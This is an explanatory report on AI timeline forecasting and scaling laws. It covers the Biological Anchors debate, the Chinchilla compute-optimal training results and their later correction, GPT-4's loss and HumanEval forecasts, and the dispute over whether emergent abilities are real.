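Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a long imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and its predecessors. Much of it recounts past attempts to use biology to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, would arrive.

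The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the part whose calculations scientists understood best. In a 1998 version of the argument, carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 a second. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had used 10^13 and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, but nobody knew how to program them to match a human, and no human-level AI followed. It may be unfair to hold Moravec to 2010 for human-level AI, since the book also speaks of human equivalence in forty years.

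Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001, using 2 × 10^16 operations a second. Around 2006, somebody on the internet added up the computation in all of evolution, got about 10^43, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's report made the same mistake with a different biological quantity.

He argued that the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He also pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. We can see that such a forecast would be silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They use computation just as differently, but we know less about it, so a forecast based on the brain's computation looks more reasonable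 than it is.

Matching a model to an animal by computing power tells us very little about what either can do. Cotra's framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should be well below mice in ability and only somewhat above bees, which she found broadly plausible. But GPT-3 could write news articles that people could barely tell from real ones, which no mouse can do, and it could not fly to a flower and home again, as a bee can.

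Cotra did include a term for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that this term treats every advance as a reduction in the compute the same method needs, when some advances make possible what no amount of compute could have achieved before. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every two or three years, then algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky thought it plainly false that someone in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with 50 times the compute. In 2006, networks with many layers mostly failed to train. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew how to get a better answer by training one big model.

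He also thought that any estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high, because knowledge accumulates. His example was mixture-of-experts, an approach that he said he did not expect to succeed but that many leading models now use.

### The replies: an upper limit is still informative

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly does not make, in particular that developers would reach transformative AI by the methods of 2020. Karnofsky himself used the report to set bounds on AI timelines (*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky, 2021), and he believed that Cotra mostly agreed with him.

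The idea is that if a known method would work with some enormous amount of computation, then whatever method people end up using will need that much or less. Cotra gave about an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount would be enough, and about a 90 percent chance that evolution's total would be. The distribution spans twenty orders of magnitude, but it still rules out quite a lot. Someone who believed that AI was centuries away would have to explain which of the two probabilities was wrong.

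Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the known method works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. But that conflicts with his claim that the estimate was predictably too high, since a method that never works gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. He let his imaginary opponent make this point and admitted "some justice to that". He then separated the two claims: the biological estimate provides almost no information about dates, and he expected AGI earlier for other reasons.

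Carl Shulman, commenting under the essay, defended the attention to hardware. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. It probably explained some of the progress in algorithms too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute.

In Alexander's 2022 review, Open Philanthropy's side makes a further reply that turned out to matter a great deal. It argues that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress, that the result isn't very sensitive to that term, and that critics can set it as high as they like and see what happens.

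### What happened to the inputs

People have since done so. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews the report using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, which used similar inputs. The table shows the factor by which each quantity grows in a year. The forecast for physical compute is the total divided by the algorithmic part.

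| Input | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, which is impressive given that the largest runs in 2020 cost a few million dollars. Most of the shortfall in physical compute arose because the models left out the length of training runs, and developers now train for longer. From GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the compute used in the largest known run grew about 3.8-fold a year, which agrees fairly well with the measured rate.

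Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error, counted in orders of magnitude. Over six years, the difference between algorithmic gains of 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 150, while the difference between 2.8 and 3.6 compounds to a factor of about 5. Cotra slowed down the published rate of algorithmic progress, but that rate was a halving every 16 months, or a gain of 1.7-fold a year, so using it unchanged would have closed only about a third of the algorithmic gap.

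The larger problem was the choice of task. Alexander cites later research that found the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the possible reductions in compute for it, while those working at the frontier still had many left to find.

Some critics had noticed that the algorithmic forecast was weak. nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and based this forecast on one paper about image classifiers, though he mentioned this almost in passing while arguing about chip prices. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organization Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the halving times instead of ranges, which made the final distribution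 too narrow.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's revision, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. So the result was very sensitive to the growth rates, contrary to what its defenders had said.

Much earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired the report, had similarly replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. This is evidence that the framework was usable, but critics argued that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, the forecast comes mainly from that person's intuitions.

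### Who came out better

Yudkowsky said that the median date was too late because the forecast did not measure the growth of knowledge, and he now looks right on both points. The distribution was broad, but according to Alexander it still gave less than a 10 percent chance to AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Karnofsky's reading holds up better because he treated the forecast as an upper limit, which faster progress does not refute.

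Yudkowsky's account of how it would happen has proved less accurate. GPT-style models did not level off just past GPT-3, and most of the progress since then can be described as a multiplier on compute, which he thought was the wrong way to describe it. Alexander sees only one real change in the trend since Cotra's report, the arrival around 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, and he considers it too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. That is debatable, because reinforcement learning changed what a model could do with a given amount of pretraining, and Cotra's equation has no term for it except the horizon length.

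The dispute has moved from the forecast's arithmetic to its consequences. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argues that Open Philanthropy used invalid reasoning to reach its timelines and then let them guide its funding.

Alexander is more generous, and counts it as a success for forecasting that the model matches current opinion once one or two inputs are corrected. But matching current opinion doesn't show that the forecast was right. The anchors remain untested, since nobody has used 10^27 operations, let alone 10^34, to train a model with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, a 10^27 run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 operations by 2020 standards, and the rough calculation that gave 4 or 5 percent now gives about 15 percent. The models of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics, but the world economy is not growing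 at 30 percent a year, which is compatible with a 15 percent chance.

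## Chinchilla: a better model from the same compute

Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. It had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on almost five times as much text, and it scored higher on nearly every test. The two models are an unusually clear example of the same amount of compute producing different results. The experiments behind Chinchilla also produced a formula that we can use to predict the loss of a model trained with 10^27 operations.

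### Gopher and Chinchilla

The largest models of 2020 and 2021 differed a lot in size but were trained on similar amounts of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Each was trained on between 270 and 300 billion tokens. This matched the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to use most of any extra compute for a larger model.

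Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked that advice by training more than 400 smaller models. They concluded that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. More detailed counts put Gopher at 5.8 to 6.3 × 10^23, so the two compute budgets were nearly equal.

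| Test | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions with 5 examples | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the best ending | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |
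| College mathematics, one of the MMLU subjects | 37.0 | 32.0 |

A group of 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla exceeded that score 15 months early, with no more compute than Gopher. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a newer optimizer, a more precise stored copy of its parameters, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the optimizer and precision changes on a model with 680 million parameters, and those changes alone clearly helped. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which may have included more of the test material. The new split between size and data probably explains most of the improvement, but some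 of it came from other differences.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which model had the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

In another set of experiments, the researchers fixed the compute and varied the model size. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, they trained models of many sizes, with the larger models trained on less text. On a chart of loss against size, the results for each budget form a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small to make good use of their text, and models to the right are too large for the little text they get. The lowest point marks the compute-optimal size for that budget.

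They also fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs. It predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training data, including ones that nobody has tried.

All three methods gave nearly the same rule. They found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, while Kaplan and colleagues had found a power of 0.73. At a power of 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind tested the two rules by training one model according to each, using 10^21 operations. The model that followed DeepMind's rule had 2.8 billion parameters and finished with a lower loss than the other, which had 4.7 billion.

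### Why the earlier answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it until the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their models. A model that they measured after 10 billion tokens was therefore still training at almost the full rate, and its loss was higher than if they had planned the run to end there.

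The effect is real, but it explains little of the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the earlier result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then corrected its set-up one piece at a time, across more than 900 training runs. The table shows their results on one collection of web text.

| Set-up | Power of compute | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute |
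|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.84 | 6.8 |
| Also counting the last layer's operations | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Also matching the schedule to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size instead, at a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1 |

The original set-up gives a power above 0.73 because 0.73 is a corrected figure. Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88, and they lowered it to account for the number of tokens they processed at each step.

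The last layer turns a model's internal calculations into a probability for each of some 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted operations. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the last layer accounts for most of the computation in the smallest ones, so small models seemed to use much less compute than they did.

The warm-up caused a similar distortion. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, which was longer than the best full training run for some small models. Those models had to be trained on extra text to finish the warm-up. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly with model size.

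Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from Chinchilla's formula. They assumed it was correct, used it to generate simulated training curves for models as small as Kaplan and colleagues', and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The fit to these curves gave a power of 0.74 to 0.78. So even if Chinchilla's formula is correct, using the 2020 method on models of the 2020 sizes would give roughly the 2020 result.

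Kaplan and colleagues' curve had still predicted GPT-3's loss well. But it forecast only what one training recipe would achieve, so its accuracy did not show that a better split of compute between model size and training data existed.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it did little harm in small runs, and adds that finding it required many expensive training runs.

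### The formula and its correction

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the floor that no amount of compute removes. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the published coefficients were wrong. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The original coefficients fitted these points badly. They also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.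 The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding one of the exponents from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published fit even worse.

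| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2085.4 | 0.3658 |

The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Gopher's data penalty is 0.132 and its size penalty only 0.050, so it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. A model that balanced the two well would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. To match Chinchilla with Gopher's 300 billion tokens, DeepMind would have needed a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

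The difference in loss is only 0.026, but Chinchilla gained 7.6 points on MMLU. Some of those points may come from DeepMind's other changes.

### The formula at 10^27 operations

For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where adding 1 percent to the model's size would help exactly as much as adding 1 percent to its text. Combined with C = 6ND, that condition gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

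With the corrected coefficients, G is 0.12 and the power is 0.513. For C = 10^27 the best model has 3.3 trillion parameters and reads 50 trillion tokens, or about 15 tokens per parameter. Its loss is

1.8172 + 0.0213 + 0.0203 = 1.859

Kaplan and colleagues' split gives a very different model. As Porian and colleagues state it, the rule is N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73. At 10^27 operations this comes to 186 trillion parameters and only 0.9 trillion tokens, so the model would read one token for every 200 parameters. In the same corrected formula, its loss is

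1.8172 + 0.0052 + 0.0886 = 1.911

A developer who used the best split would reach a loss of 1.911 with about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, so choosing the wrong split at 10^27 would waste about 99 percent of the compute.

That figure assumes a rule that nobody would have followed all the way to 10^27 operations. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down long before that point, and OpenAI had already departed from the rule with GPT-3. Under the rule, GPT-3 would have had about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, but OpenAI chose 175 billion and 300 billion. By the corrected formula, OpenAI's choice wasted about 40 percent of GPT-3's compute.

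The penalty for the wrong split grows with the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives an expression for it from DeepMind's original coefficients, which gives a compute multiplier of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations and about 380 at 10^27. The corrected coefficients give 96 at 10^27, so the multiplier at that budget is uncertain by a factor of about four, even for a change this well understood.

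DeepMind's original coefficients also give a different forecast for the best possible run. They recommend 1.2 trillion parameters and 137 trillion tokens, with a loss of

1.6934 + 0.0324 + 0.0385 = 1.764

| Coefficients | Split | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Best | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 |
| Corrected | Kaplan and colleagues | 186 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.911 |
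| Original | Best | 1.2 trillion | 137 trillion | 1.764 |

The two forecasts for a well-split run differ by 0.095, although both formulas were fitted to the same experiments. By the corrected formula, going from 10^26 to 10^27 operations lowers the loss by 0.021, less than a quarter of that difference, and going on to 10^28 lowers it by another 0.014. The original forecast is below the corrected formula's floor of 1.817.

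All of these numbers are far outside the range of the data. The largest of the nine compute budgets was 3 × 10^21 operations, and 10^27 is more than 300,000 times larger. The largest models in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The recommended model is 200 times as large and would be trained on 100 times as much text. Chinchilla itself is a useful check at an intermediate scale, but a 10^27 run would use 1,700 times as much compute as Chinchilla did.

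Small errors also matter more near the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the floor with a standard error of 0.03, twice the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^27 operations. They could read each loss from the chart only to within about 0.01. The floor also depends on the text and the tokenizer, and Gundlach and colleagues list fitted values from 1.68 to 2.01 for similar web collections. A developer in 2026 would have to refit the formula to its own data and could not expect a loss of exactly 1.859.

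The formula is much more useful for choosing how to split compute between model size and data than for forecasting the loss. If the corrected coefficients are right but the developer follows the original ones and trains the model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the loss would be 1.862 when 1.859 was possible. Missing the best model size by a factor of two or three raises the loss only slightly, but Kaplan and colleagues' rule misses it by a factor of 56.

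### Smaller models, trained for longer

Compute-optimal training doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model. Running it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model needs less. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added this compute to the formula in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They found that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Researchers call this overtraining, though the model keeps improving throughout.

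By the corrected formula, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter, reaches the same loss of 1.859 as the compute-optimal model at 10^27 operations. Training it takes 36 percent more compute, but running it takes less than half as much. After about 100 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved in running the model equals the extra compute spent on training. 100 million people each using 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in 100 days.

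Developers have trained small models on many more tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists several examples, including Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion (nearly 900 per parameter). The paper argues that overtraining is also worthwhile when a model attempts each problem many times, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute.

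Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality was still improving at that extreme. They found that a formula fitted only at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimates how much the extra tokens help, so the 36 percent in the example is probably too low.

A developer may overtrain a smaller model, deliberately accepting a higher loss, so that the model is cheaper to run for many users. With 10^27 training operations, such a model would be worse than the best one that could be trained with the same compute. An outsider who knew only the compute could not tell which kind the developer had trained.

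### The supply of text

All these recipes need a lot of text. The best split at 10^27 operations uses 50 trillion tokens, more than three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and the overtrained version uses ten times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues warned in 2022 that their rule would require far more text than anyone was then using, and expected larger datasets to help only if the quality stayed high.

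If a developer had only 15 trillion good tokens and used each one once, the model would have 11 trillion parameters under the corrected formula. The loss would be 1.863, about what a run that split its compute well between parameters and tokens would reach with 60 percent as much compute. The increase in loss is modest, but the finished model would cost more than three times as much to run.

The developer could also repeat the text. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia more than three times over. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the formula that replaces D with a smaller number, in which a repeated token counts for less than a new one, and for less still with each further repetition. This version also counts parameters for less when the model is too large for the amount of new text available.

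### Sparse models

DeepMind fitted the formula to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, N could mean either the active parameters, which determine the compute needed, or the total parameters, which better reflect how much the model can store. In DeepSeek-V3, the total is about 18 times the active count, so the formula doesn't directly apply to such a model.

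Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other research that a mixture of experts has a compute multiplier of about 2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a figure of up to 3 for DeepSeek's more refined design. If a multiplier of 2 to 3 held at 10^27 operations, it would lower the loss by 0.005 to 0.007, a third to a half of the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

### Is 20 tokens per parameter still the best ratio?

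Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but the original experiments don't determine it very precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs above 10^26 operations, the data were compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains where the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from. If the exponents a and b are equal, the best ratio is the same at every budget and depends on A and B. With both exponents at 0.35, B has to be 2.85 times A to give a ratio of 20. Even a small difference between the exponents makes the best ratio change as compute grows. That is why DeepMind's original coefficients, with a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, give 113 tokens per parameter at 10^27 operations, while the corrected ones give 15.

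Recent papers disagree about whether the best ratio changes with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer text collections, with no clear trend as compute increased. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that both exponents are exactly one third, which would keep the ratio constant. It finds that Chinchilla's data fit this well. If the theory is right, researchers only need to measure A and B, which depend on the training recipe.

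*Skaling* (2026) instead finds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10^25 operations, its formula and two independent estimates give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while extrapolating a formula of Chinchilla's type gives about 380. If the decline continued at the same rate, the best ratio at 10^27 operations would be between 13 and 26, and a dense model would have 2.5 to 3.6 trillion parameters. The corrected Chinchilla formula, fitted to much older experiments, gives 3.3 trillion.

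## GPT-4: predicting test scores from smaller models

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published two forecasts it had made while the model was still training, one of the final loss and the other of the success rate on programming problems. Both were accurate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a run of that size is too expensive for much trial and error, so the company had developed training methods that behaved predictably from small models to large ones.

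Unlike Chinchilla's formula, the programming forecast predicted an ability that users care about. But it covered only part of one test, and later attempts to predict a wider range of scores have had mixed results.

### The two forecasts

For the loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law of the usual form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

where c is the floor. The fit used models trained by the same methods with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest of the small models took about 2 × 10^21. At the same ratio, a developer could forecast the loss of a 10^27 run from models of 10^23 operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took.

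The programming problems came from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. The pass rate on a single problem sometimes falls as models grow, but OpenAI found a regular pattern in the average of the logarithms:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. With invented numbers, suppose that the left side is 2.0 for a small model and that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.7. Three such increases bring it down to 1.4, 0.98 and 0.69, and the typical pass rate rises from 14 percent to 25, 38 and then 50. OpenAI fitted its version to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

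The logarithm of a pass rate is undefined when a model fails every attempt, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

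So the method could not predict when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed to solve. It also doesn't give the usual headline score, which averages pass rates rather than their logarithms. Two problems with pass rates of 50 percent each have about the same average logarithm as two with 90 and 28 percent, but their average pass rates are 50 and 59 percent. The report contains no advance forecast of GPT-4's score on the whole of HumanEval, which was 67 percent, up from 48 percent for GPT-3.5.

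GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task, "hindsight neglect", which came from a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. The model reads about a bet and how it turned out, then judges whether taking it was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, but the outcome suggests the wrong one. Earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, so a line through their scores would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

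OpenAI published no forecasts of GPT-4's exam results, which were uneven. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10 percent. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, up from 12, but only 3 of the 45 hard ones, up from 0. Its score on one American school mathematics contest rose from 30 to 60 out of 150, but its score on the version for younger students fell from 36 to 30.

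### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that, like GPT-3's addition, appeared suddenly in larger models. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a typical chart, the score stays at the level of random guessing while compute grows by orders of magnitude, then climbs well above it.

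| Ability | Model | Operations at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, writing out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematics word problems, reasoning step by step | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average over 57 exam subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
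| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The highest of these thresholds is almost 30,000 times the lowest. Four of the six are well above 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train the largest models behind its programming forecast. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while GPT-4 scored 86 percent. Someone with only those smaller models' scores would probably have seen no trend from which to predict GPT-4's.

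Repeated failures can also mislead forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

The benefit of a training method can also depend on scale. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models worse if they were trained with 7 × 10^21 operations or fewer, and helped only at about 10^23. A developer who had tested it only on small models would have dropped a method that became standard.

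The thresholds also vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance with less training compute. They suggest that the greater share of code and non-English text in PaLM's training data, and the splitting of numbers into single digits, may have helped. Nobody has separated these causes, because retraining a model to test each one would have cost too much.

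### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. For ten-token answers, as in the earlier example of a ten-digit sum, the formula gives these results.

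| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9 each removes two errors per answer, but the first step hardly changes the score, while the second raises it by 32 points. The jump looks even sharper on a small test. With 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, and it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

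The researchers tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more problems, even the smallest model scored above zero.

They also looked at the jumps that others had reported on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92 percent of the jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one requiring the answer to match exactly and the other requiring the model to rank the correct option first. When the researchers rescored the tasks for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. BIG-bench also has roughly 88,000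 combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, so a few should show jumps by chance.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cut-off, an "ability" appeared suddenly.

### What the scoring argument does not explain

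Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and some jumps remain when the scoring changes. If a two-digit addition requires two correct digits, GPT-3's scores imply per-digit accuracies of 30, 34 and 74 percent at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which is still a jump. No GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters was available for the 2023 tests, so a smooth line through the scores is little evidence of what happened between those sizes.

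*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. Scores began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), mentions another kind of jump that remains. When researchers repeat a training run with a different random starting point, the results can fall into two separate clusters instead of spreading around an average.

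Forecasters can't use smooth scoring to predict when the useful score will rise, either. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. The formula p^L requires a prediction of p for the larger model, and a large L magnifies the effect of any error in p. With ten tokens, predicting 0.93 when the truth is 0.90 gives a score of 48 percent instead of 35. For many purposes the strict score is the one that matters, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

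### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

The formula for long answers doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the model just picks an option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the difficulty of predicting scores on these tests to how the model spreads probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

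They tracked individual questions across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, so the result also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options. After this step, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

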